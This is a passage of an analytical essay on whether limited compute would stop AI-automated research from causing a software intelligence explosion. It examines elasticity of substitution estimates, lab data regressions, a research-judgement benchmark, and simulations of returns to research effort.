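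The history of AI covers a wider range of compute per researcher. In the discussion under the web forum version of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four. If compute per researcher rose 100,000-fold and the two inputs have equal weights today, the CES function with ρ = −0.4 puts compute's share at the start of that period at 99%, so extra researchers would have made almost no difference then. With ρ = −0.2, compute's share would have been 91%. Greenblatt found this hard to believe, and Davidson agreed that it was a good reason to put ρ above −0.2 in this simple model.

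A sceptic could argue that better tools have made researchers more productive, so that effective labour grew faster than the number of people. A sceptic could also argue that the relevant input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, which has grown far less than compute has. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that labour and compute were strong substitutes or almost perfect complements, depending on whether the input was defined as compute or as the number of these experiments.

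### Smarter researchers

The manufacturing studies compare plants with different numbers of workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind AI 2027, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The researchers' median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster.

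This conflicts with the figure from manufacturing. In the CES function, a smarter researcher counts as several ordinary ones, so the ceiling doesn't change. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is a 5.7-fold speedup, so neither more researchers nor smarter ones could make research six times faster. Even with ρ = −0.2, a sixfold speedup would take the equivalent of 100 times as many median researchers.

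So either the eight researchers guessed too high, or σ is larger than in manufacturing, or talent has an effect that the function omits. The last explanation is quite plausible, because a good researcher chooses more informative experiments and stops the hopeless ones early, which makes each chip more useful as well as adding labour. If smarter AI researchers made each chip more useful without limit, fixed hardware would not impose a fixed ceiling.

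A sceptic can point out that eight guesses are very weak evidence, and that this kind of judgement may itself depend on experiments. One commenter on the forum version argued that researchers learn which ideas are promising through contact with experiments at the frontier, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the frontier moves. Davidson replied that AI systems could pool their experience. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance the field by one step, a human expert might see ten of them, but copies of an AI system could learn from all 1,000. Pooling would get more out of each experiment but wouldn't increase the number of experiments.

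### Are the implied ceilings too low?

Davidson also judges values of ρ by the ceilings they imply. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights gives ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He argues that a lab with trillions of superintelligent researchers could improve every part of its software, run smaller experiments, design them better and develop entirely new approaches, while a washing-machine factory with unlimited staff would have far less to gain. He bases these judgements on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers.

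A sceptic can accept a low ceiling, which Davidson calls a viable position. Greenblatt challenges it by imagining a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of whom are only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He thinks this company might make progress about ten times more slowly. If so, it would be odd for the benefits of better researchers to stop at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Chan and colleagues reason similarly, and expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers were ten times slower.

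However, the CES function is consistent with both intuitions. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, cutting labour to a hundredth of its present level makes research 26 times slower, while raising it a hundredfold makes research only 3.9 times faster. It is not much of a coincidence that labs are now at a point where less labour would hurt badly and more would help only modestly, because a lab that minimises its costs will avoid a large excess of either input. The aliens' employer would presumably buy fewer chips and hire more aliens. These thought experiments show that researchers are valuable today, which most sceptics accept, but they can't show the most that adding labour could speed up research.

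### Research that needs little compute

The remaining replies concern the premises about experiments. Davidson objects that a CES function with negative ρ treats research as a chain only as strong as its weakest link, whereas a lab may have several routes to better AI and need only one to work. It might extrapolate from very small experiments, write better software around existing models, or have models generate data to train their successors. Each route has its own value of ρ, and the lab can choose the route with the most favourable value. He also argues that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, as long as small experiments remain informative.

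Economists have measured switching between routes in manufacturing. When wages rise, customers shift from plants that rely heavily on labour to plants that rely more on machines. Oberfield and Raval attribute about a third of substitution in manufacturing to this switching, yet σ for the whole sector was still well below 1. Switching raised σ only a little because plants in the same industry used fairly similar mixes of labour and capital. Research projects may well differ more than factories do, since some improvements need only a few chips for an afternoon and others need thousands for weeks, in which case switching would raise σ by more.

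Ways to make progress with little compute may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so it can improve at most twofold. They also consider an AI system that can speed up only one of two necessary processes. If each process accounts for half of training compute and the AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, total compute falls only to 50.5% of what it was, so the software level doesn't quite double. Further progress then depends on the other process, which may be the one that needs large experiments. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for the early part of an acceleration, when improvements that need little compute are still available.

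### Davidson's range

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. An earlier report he co-wrote assumed ρ = 0, which he now considers probably a bit too high. He defines a software intelligence explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware, and puts the chance of one happening despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He calls the numbers very tentative.

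He also expects compute bottlenecks to have little effect early on, because values of ρ within his range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the results differ substantially well before then. With equal weights, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by 32 if ρ is 0 but by only 10 if ρ is −0.2, a threefold difference that would noticeably change a forecast.

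The range depends on the assumption of equal weights. Davidson treats a ceiling of 30 as roughly the lowest believable one, but it corresponds to ρ = −0.2 only if w is 1/2. If compute's weight is 2/3, as Anthropic's spending suggests, the same ceiling requires ρ of about −0.12. Someone who is confident about the ceiling should therefore move ρ closer to zero. If they are instead confident that ρ is −0.2, they should expect a lower ceiling, and a thousand times as much labour would multiply research effort by only about 4.

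## Estimates from four AI labs, and whether the input is compute or experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from data on AI labs, whereas Davidson's range for ρ rests on his own judgement and the manufacturing estimates use data from factories. They collected yearly figures on staff, pay, training compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Eleven of these are for DeepMind, and DeepSeek's data begin only in 2023.

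### How prices reveal σ

Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to staff. σ measures how strongly a lab's mix of inputs responds to relative prices, so if labs choose the cheapest mix, σ can be estimated from the rise in compute per employee.

Let P be the price of a unit of labour divided by the price of a unit of compute. At the cheapest mix, P equals the ratio of what one more unit of each input adds to research effort. For the CES function, with w again standing for compute's weight, this gives

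P = [(1 − w)/w] × (K/L)^(1/σ)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

log(K/L) = σ × log(w/(1 − w)) + σ × log P

The first term on the right is a constant, so plotting compute per employee against relative price on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with slope σ. The regression includes a separate constant for each firm, so a firm that always uses a lot of compute does not distort the slope.

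The second version of the model replaces compute with the number of experiments near the size of the lab's largest training runs. As those runs grow, a useful experiment may have to grow with them. If T is the lab's training compute in a year, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run is

N = x × K/T

Here x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a lab can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size of a full run, x is 1,000. Putting N into the CES function in place of K, and assuming that x stays the same, leads to

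log(K/L) = constant + σ × log P + (1 − σ) × log T

The only difference in practice is that the regression now also controls for training compute.

### Opposite answers from the same data

The estimate of σ was 2.58 with compute as the input, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, it was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that a lab can use labour and experiments only in fixed proportions. With equal weights on the two inputs, a thousandfold rise in labour alone would multiply research effort by about 330 if σ is 2.58, and would not raise it if σ is zero.

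| Data or method | σ, compute as the input | σ, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Local wages used to correct for demand | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An example with invented numbers shows how one dataset can do this. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to pay, while a lab's compute per employee rises a hundredfold and its training runs grow a thousandfold. The lab's spending on compute then rises tenfold relative to its spending on staff.

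If the input is compute, its price relative to pay has fallen tenfold and its use per employee has risen a hundredfold, which implies a σ of 2. The same figures imply a σ of 0.5 if the input is near-frontier experiments. Each experiment needs a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times as much relative to pay, and the lab runs a tenth as many per employee. A hundredfold rise in price has therefore cut use only tenfold.

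Both observers agree that the lab spends a growing share of its budget on compute. If the price of what it buys fell, the lab is behaving as though the inputs are substitutes, whereas if the price rose, the lab is paying more for something it cannot easily replace.

### How far to trust the estimates

The staff figures come from PitchBook, a business database, and include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. This doesn't bias the estimates if researchers were a constant fraction of staff. But OpenAI and Anthropic both began selling products during the period, which may have lowered that fraction. If so, compute per researcher rose faster than compute per employee, and the true σ in the first regression would be above 2.58.

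The pay figures are partly guesswork. Financial statements cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. They also assumed that salary always makes up 40% of total pay. If stock became a larger part of pay over the decade, true pay rose faster than their figures show and the estimate of 2.58 is too high. The main results probably don't depend on the guesswork, though, because DeepMind has the best pay data and its data alone give similar results.

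The figures for research compute are much weaker. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. It may be far off even for OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three.

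If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, the error would change only the constant and would not bias the slope. The authors gave this answer after a critic calculated that their method valued OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, although the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. They accepted that such a large gap should reduce confidence in the results. If the ratio changed over time, the slopes are wrong too.

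The fixed ratio causes a more basic problem for the second regression. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then K/T never changes, and neither does the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this in a footnote and say that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels out of K/T, the regression relates staff numbers to relative prices and training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that, at a given level of training compute, labs had slightly more staff when labour was relatively expensive, and it gives no information about how many experiments they ran.

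Prices may also respond to demand. When AI looks promising, labs hire aggressively, which pushes up pay, and they also buy more chips. Pay and compute per employee would then rise together even if neither input could replace the other. To correct for this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the change in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers could predict, assuming that these wages affect a lab's mix of inputs only through what it pays. Their results barely changed. But this correction can't separate substitution from everything else that changed steadily over the decade, and much of the variation in the data comes from labs' enormous increase in training compute.

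The stated uncertainty is wide even without these problems. After allowing for errors in the data, the standard errors are 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, so the 95% ranges are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The upper end of the second range matches the manufacturing figure that Epoch AI used. With data from 2020 onwards, the first estimate falls to 1.49 and is no longer clearly above 1.

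When Whitfill and Wu first published the results online, they leaned towards the version with near-frontier experiments and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if compute were the right input, controlling for training compute should not have changed the answer, but acknowledged that this reasoning fails if both versions are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and it applies equally to the estimate of 2.58 and the estimate near zero.

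### Do cheaper experiments count?

Better data on labs would not settle which version is right, because the disagreement is partly about what kind of experiment researchers can learn from.

Davidson had already argued that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Commenting on Whitfill and Wu's results, he pointed out that doubling software efficiency would give a lab twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs grow together, progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware even if σ is below 1.

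The authors agreed, provided the same advances make both AI researchers and experiments cheaper. Another participant doubted that the same advances would do both, since experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers' work involves running them. Davidson accepted that the two might improve at different rates. If they do, and the inputs are complements, the slower one eventually holds back the other.

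Davidson's argument also affects the first regression. If software made each chip more productive, the effective price of compute fell faster than rental prices did. The authors assumed that software efficiency doubled every eight months and re-estimated σ at 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper's appendix also reports this figure and describes it as qualitatively similar to the main result, but the point estimate makes the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

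However, the authors' equation for this adjustment seems to leave out a step. It adjusts only the price of compute, but more productive chips also give each employee more effective compute. Adjusting both sides of the equation and treating all the trends as steady gives a σ of about 1.5. This makes sense because compute's share of spending rose while its price fell, and including software gains only makes the fall in price steeper.

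None of this helps if only near-frontier experiments are informative. Better software makes the largest training run and the experiments equally more productive, so it cancels out of K/T. With fixed hardware, the number of useful experiments is therefore fixed too. The authors suggested one way around this, which they had not fully worked out. A lab could stop trying to build more capable models for a while and instead find ways to train models as good as its present ones with less compute. Its training runs would shrink, so it could run more experiments of comparable size.

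How well this works depends on whether improvements found at small scale carry over to large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If these estimates are right, many of the most valuable improvements would look unimpressive in a small experiment. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the resulting case for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky.

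In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential to software progress. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

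One reader replied that the number may not have fallen inside each lab. A company that once spent $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still spend half of that on 500 experiments, each using a thousandth of the full budget. Davidson thought labs had increased their largest runs faster than their total compute, but said he was not confident. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 supports the reader's point. If 90% of research and development compute was left over after final runs, the remainder would have been enough for about 900 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as all the final runs together.

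Even a constant number of experiments is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero. Labs' staff grew severalfold, but if labour and experiments had to be used in fixed proportions, the extra people would have added nothing. Research effort would have stayed constant while ideas became harder to find, so progress should have slowed unless researchers were learning more from each experiment or from smaller ones. In either case, labour could partly make up for a shortage of large experiments.

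A σ of about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4) is easier to defend. Davidson conceded that a bottleneck based on near-frontier experiments fits the history better than one based on raw compute. After allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, he guessed that labour had grown perhaps tenfold relative to these experiments. At this σ, experiments would have become a tighter constraint, but extra researchers could still contribute something, which seemed to him roughly realistic.

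Some forecasters go further and leave labour out of their models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to software progress, because the assumption is plausible and simplifies the calculation. In such a model, automating research labour would not bring any milestone forward.

### Better judgement and less compute

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers said that abundant AI labour could probably get much more out of limited compute, for example by removing subtle bugs from experiments. They thought AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how unsure they were.

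*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability directly. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept them secret so that models could not have seen them in training. In each run, the model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, but writes no experimental code. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiments on one Nvidia H100 chip. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

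Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding agent and the same budgets, and the best human attempt at each task was the baseline for comparison. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 16, the model's compute efficiency on that run would be 2.5 times the expert's.

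Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested. Averaged across tasks, it was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because results differed greatly between tasks. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

More thinking also seems to save compute. An older model, Opus 5.0, became more efficient as it generated more tokens. In one setup, Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient as at its normal maximum effort, although the range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. It also raised the total cost by 53%. No published result comes much closer to measuring the trade-off between AI labour and experimental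 compute.

A saving of 2.3 times is mainly evidence against a σ near zero, where no amount of talent would save any compute. In the CES function with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, unlimited labour could cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of up to 5.7, so a sceptic who accepts the manufacturing estimate can also accept a saving of 2.3 times.

The trend could matter more than the present level. Jaffe and Sherburn treat good judgement as a multiplier on experimental compute, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling the chips. If they are right, the ceiling on research effort rises as AI systems' judgement improves. They put their measured trend into a timeline model by the forecasters behind AI 2027, using one forecaster's settings from August 2026, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation,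 and it assumes that the trend continues and also holds in frontier research.

There are good reasons to doubt that second assumption. Every benchmark task fits on one chip and has a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models also never had to choose which problem to work on. Because each run used one chip for one experiment at a time, the benchmark measures time saved on the same hardware. A lab that runs thousands of experiments at once may not save as much.

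The models were better at reaching good results with little compute than at reaching new ones. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts' and ignoring the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one. It is unknown whether better judgement would save as much compute in a search for an entirely new architecture.

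### Experiments that could measure σ

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill argued in 2025 that statistical work on existing data had yielded most of what it could. They proposed giving researchers compute budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how much software progress they made. Randomizing the budgets would avoid a bias in data from ordinary labs, where managers probably give the most chips to the most promising projects, so a simple comparison would exaggerate how much the chips contribute.

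Varying compute alone would measure compute's elasticity at the present mix of inputs. Finding σ would also require varying labour, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, to see whether the value of extra labour depends on the compute available. Suppose that ten times as much labour doubles progress for teams with plenty of chips. It should also double progress for teams with few chips if σ is 1, but help them less if σ is below 1. Using AI labour would allow tests of hundredfold or thousandfold increases, far larger than any in the labs' hiring records. A setup like Jaffe and Sherburn's could do this cheaply on a small scale, since an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

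Ho and Whitfill also proposed taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in larger and larger ones. If the gains persist, labs can learn from small experiments, and compute is the better measure of the input. If the gains often disappear, the number of near-frontier experiments is the better measure. The largest of these tests would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run them.

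## Diminishing returns and the return to research effort

Progress may slow even in a lab with plenty of labour and experiments, because software gets harder to improve as the easy ideas run out. But better software lets the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds progress up. The return to research, r, compares these two effects. It is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

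Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates r with a toy model. A lab starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop them long before that. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, and if it were exactly 1, every doubling would take the same time.

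### Measuring r from growth rates

The Jones equation gives the proportional growth rate of software as R^λ / A^β, up to a constant. If software has been growing at a steady rate, this ratio has not changed, so R^λ has grown exactly as fast as A^β. Writing g_A and g_R for the growth rates of software and research effort,

λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

These are continuous growth rates, so a rate of 1.1 a year means threefold growth (e^1.1 ≈ 3).

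Under constant returns to scale, the growth rate of research effort is an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by their shares:

g_R = s × g_L + (1 − s) × g_K

The labour share s therefore affects a forecast both by changing the estimate of r from past data and by determining how much research effort rises when AI adds only labour.

The formula g_A / g_R assumes steady growth. If software progress has been speeding up, as it may have done since the first reasoning models, then research effort has been growing faster than needed to offset the rising difficulty of finding improvements, and the formula understates r.

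### When progress would accelerate

Suppose that AI systems do all the research labour and the lab's hardware is fixed. Most models then assume that research labour is proportional to A, the level of software. Chan and colleagues point out that this is exactly right if A measures how efficiently AI systems run. If A measures how efficiently labs can train them, better software produces more capable researchers rather than more of them, and the assumption holds only if the gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in numbers. Ord calls the first case a "labour explosion", because the AI systems never get smarter, and regards it as something of a lower bound.

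Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for explosive growth, which depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

- **σ above 1.** Labour can fully make up for missing compute, so research effort eventually grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- **σ equal to 1.** Research effort grows only as A^s, because experimental compute is fixed, so progress accelerates if s × r is above 1. This product is the labour-only return.
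- **σ below 1.** Research effort approaches a ceiling, after which the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(−β). It rises only if β is negative, meaning that software gets easier to improve as it advances. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The last condition applies to the long run, and progress could accelerate for a while before research effort nears its ceiling. Progress accelerates as long as r times labour's elasticity at the current mix of inputs is above 1. But with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold rise in labour reduces that elasticity to 0.2, so r would have to be above 5 for the acceleration to continue. A lab that automated its research and so increased its labour a thousandfold in one jump would probably get a single large speed-up and then slow down.

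Davidson argues that better software also multiplies the number of experiments. If so, research effort doubles with each doubling of the software level, whatever the value of σ. The condition then becomes r > 1, which does not depend on the labour share.

However, the share comes back through the measurement of r. If better software will make experiments cheaper in future, it presumably did so in the past, which means that the number of experiments grew at g_K + g_A and research effort grew faster than the chips alone suggest. This lowers the estimate of r. Putting the new growth rate into the formula and rearranging, r is above 1 only if

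g_A > g_L + [(1 − s)/s] × g_K

The Cobb-Douglas case leads to the same inequality whether or not experiments come to need less compute. Experiments that need less compute therefore don't help the case for an explosion if σ is 1. They matter a great deal if σ is below 1, because they remove the ceiling, unless only near-frontier experiments are informative.

### The figures for OpenAI

Anson Ho and Whitfill applied the growth formula to OpenAI in the years after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the annual growth rate of its compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold a year), of its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold) and of software for language models at 1.1 (threefold). For compute's share they used two thirds, the midpoint of two estimates. The first, 0.59, comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget and is what remains after the labour share of 0.41 calculated earlier. The second, about 0.75, counts only research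 staff, includes their stock compensation and uses a broader definition of research compute.

Research effort therefore grew at 1/3 × 0.85 + 2/3 × 1.3, or 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96, which is so close to 1 that the true value could be above or below 1 if the data are slightly wrong. The labour-only return is a third of that, or 0.32. With a Cobb-Douglas function and fixed hardware, an explosion would need a return three times as high.

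The choice of labour share hardly affects r, because OpenAI's labour and compute both grew quickly. As s rises from 0.13 to 0.7, r rises only from 0.89 to 1.12, while the labour-only return rises from 0.12 to 0.78. The choice of budget shares therefore matters mainly for estimating what AI labour could do without more chips.

The compute figure makes r look too high because it tracks OpenAI's annual spending on compute. Computation got cheaper over the period, so the amount of compute must have grown faster than the spending.

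### Estimates that count only researchers

Most published estimates of r divide software growth by growth in the number of researchers or papers in a field, and leave out growth in compute.

| Field | Source | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
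| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | 1.6 | not given |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | not given |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Epoch AI, cited by Eth and Davidson | 3.5 | not given |

The intervals cover 90% of the probability. All but one of the central estimates are above 1, which is the main evidence that a software intelligence explosion is possible. But if compute also contributed to past progress, these estimates wrongly attribute its contribution to researchers. The error can be large. For OpenAI, dividing software growth by staff growth alone gives 1.29, which seems to imply that an explosion is possible, whereas the labour-only return is 0.32.

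Ho and Whitfill intended their paper counts as a proxy for all research effort, including compute. They noted that if compute's share is two thirds, holding hardware fixed would cut every estimate by a factor of three. That would bring all their central estimates below 1. If the counts track only labour, the cut should be larger, by a factor of about four at OpenAI's growth rates.

Eth and Davidson treat compute more loosely. They start from the estimates in the table and raise them, because the underlying data mostly cover pretraining. Improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and so could new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing throughout this period and progress might have been slower without that growth.

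A Cobb-Douglas function implies that r should be halved if labour's share is 0.5. With a share of one third, a range of 1 to 4 would fall to between 0.3 and 1.3, mostly below the threshold. Eth and Davidson give reasons for a milder cut, including experiments that use less compute and research that needs little of it. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from experiments with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that researchers may have been making easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and that those gains would stop if hardware stopped growing.

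They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" on fixed hardware. Even without one, progress could be very fast for a time. If software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold within a year.

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. They leave out compute bottlenecks, and their λ is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. With a λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.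 If experiments have a share of two thirds and don't grow, Chan and colleagues' λ and β imply that each doubling takes 46% longer than the last.

### A simulation with labour and compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, explicitly includes experimental compute. In their scenario, a lab replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Experimental compute stays fixed, the production function is Cobb-Douglas, and labour's share is 0.5. Their median settings correspond to λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so r is 2.4 and the labour-only return is 1.2.

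They did not get the figure of 1.2 from λ and β, however. They began with the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step:

| Adjustment | Labour-only return |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
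| No new hardware scales to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

The largest adjustment doubles the return to account for gains in capability. Davidson and Houlden judge that a twofold gain in training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Applying this adjustment and the one for later improvements to OpenAI's labour-only return of 0.32 raises it to 0.93. Most of the difference between 0.32 and 1.2 therefore comes from what counts as a doubling of software, and relatively little from the treatment of compute.

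The two steps for hardware together remove 58% of the return, slightly more than a labour share of 0.5 implies. If the labour share were one third and Davidson and Houlden's λ and β stayed the same, the labour-only return would be 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden would object to this change because they regard the labour-only return as the quantity that the evidence measures. In their simulation, a different share therefore changes the implied β and leaves the return unchanged. This is reasonable only if their rough deductions for hardware already capture what compute contributed to past progress.

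The labour share has a more direct effect on the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden apply the discount for duplicated work to the 30-fold rise in numbers but not to the 30-fold rise in thinking speed. With a share of 0.5, the larger numbers speed up software progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking speeds it up 5.5-fold, for a combined speed-up of about 15-fold. With a share of one third, the combined speed-up is only about sixfold. Their other methods, mostly surveys of AI researchers, gave figures between 10 and 28 for comparable systems. They settled on a median of 8, within a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

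The simulation draws each setting at random from a range. The labour-only return runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and the room for improvement before software reaches its limits runs from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The return falls steadily to zero as software nears those limits. The results are as follows:

| Amount of AI progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
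| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

"Three years' worth" means three years of recent AI progress from hardware and software combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so the lab has to make six years of software progress in one. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model barely changes the results. If AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years instead of arriving at once, the chance of ten years' progress in one rises to 32%, though that version also starts from more favourable returns.

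They also give a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump. This estimate comes almost entirely from the range they chose for the labour-only return, since 58% of their distribution for it lies above 1. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The model also assumes that σ is 1, which Davidson had said a few months earlier was probably a bit too high.

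### How fast software improves

Any error in the estimated growth rate of software leads directly to an error in r. Epoch AI collected estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Two studies estimate a fall of about threefold, another sixfold, and a fourth 16-fold. Other methods in the sixfold study gave 10-fold and 20-fold. The 95% interval for one of the threefold estimates runs from 1.5 to 64. Ho, who wrote the review, guesses about 10-fold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

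The next table combines the 3-fold and 10-fold rates with OpenAI's input growth, assuming a Cobb-Douglas function.

| Labour share s | Labour-only return, 3-fold progress | Labour-only return, 10-fold progress | Yearly progress needed for a return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | over 10,000-fold |
| 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 31-fold |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 15-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 1.64 | 4-fold |

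At 10-fold progress, an explosion on fixed hardware requires a labour share above about 0.47, which is higher than most estimates from the labs' spending. At 3-fold progress, it requires a share above 0.84, which is higher than even the figure for US research as a whole.

Ho expects the faster rate to raise estimates of r "several-fold". The growth formula gives a smaller increase because it uses logarithms, so moving from 3-fold to 10-fold progress multiplies r by 2.1.

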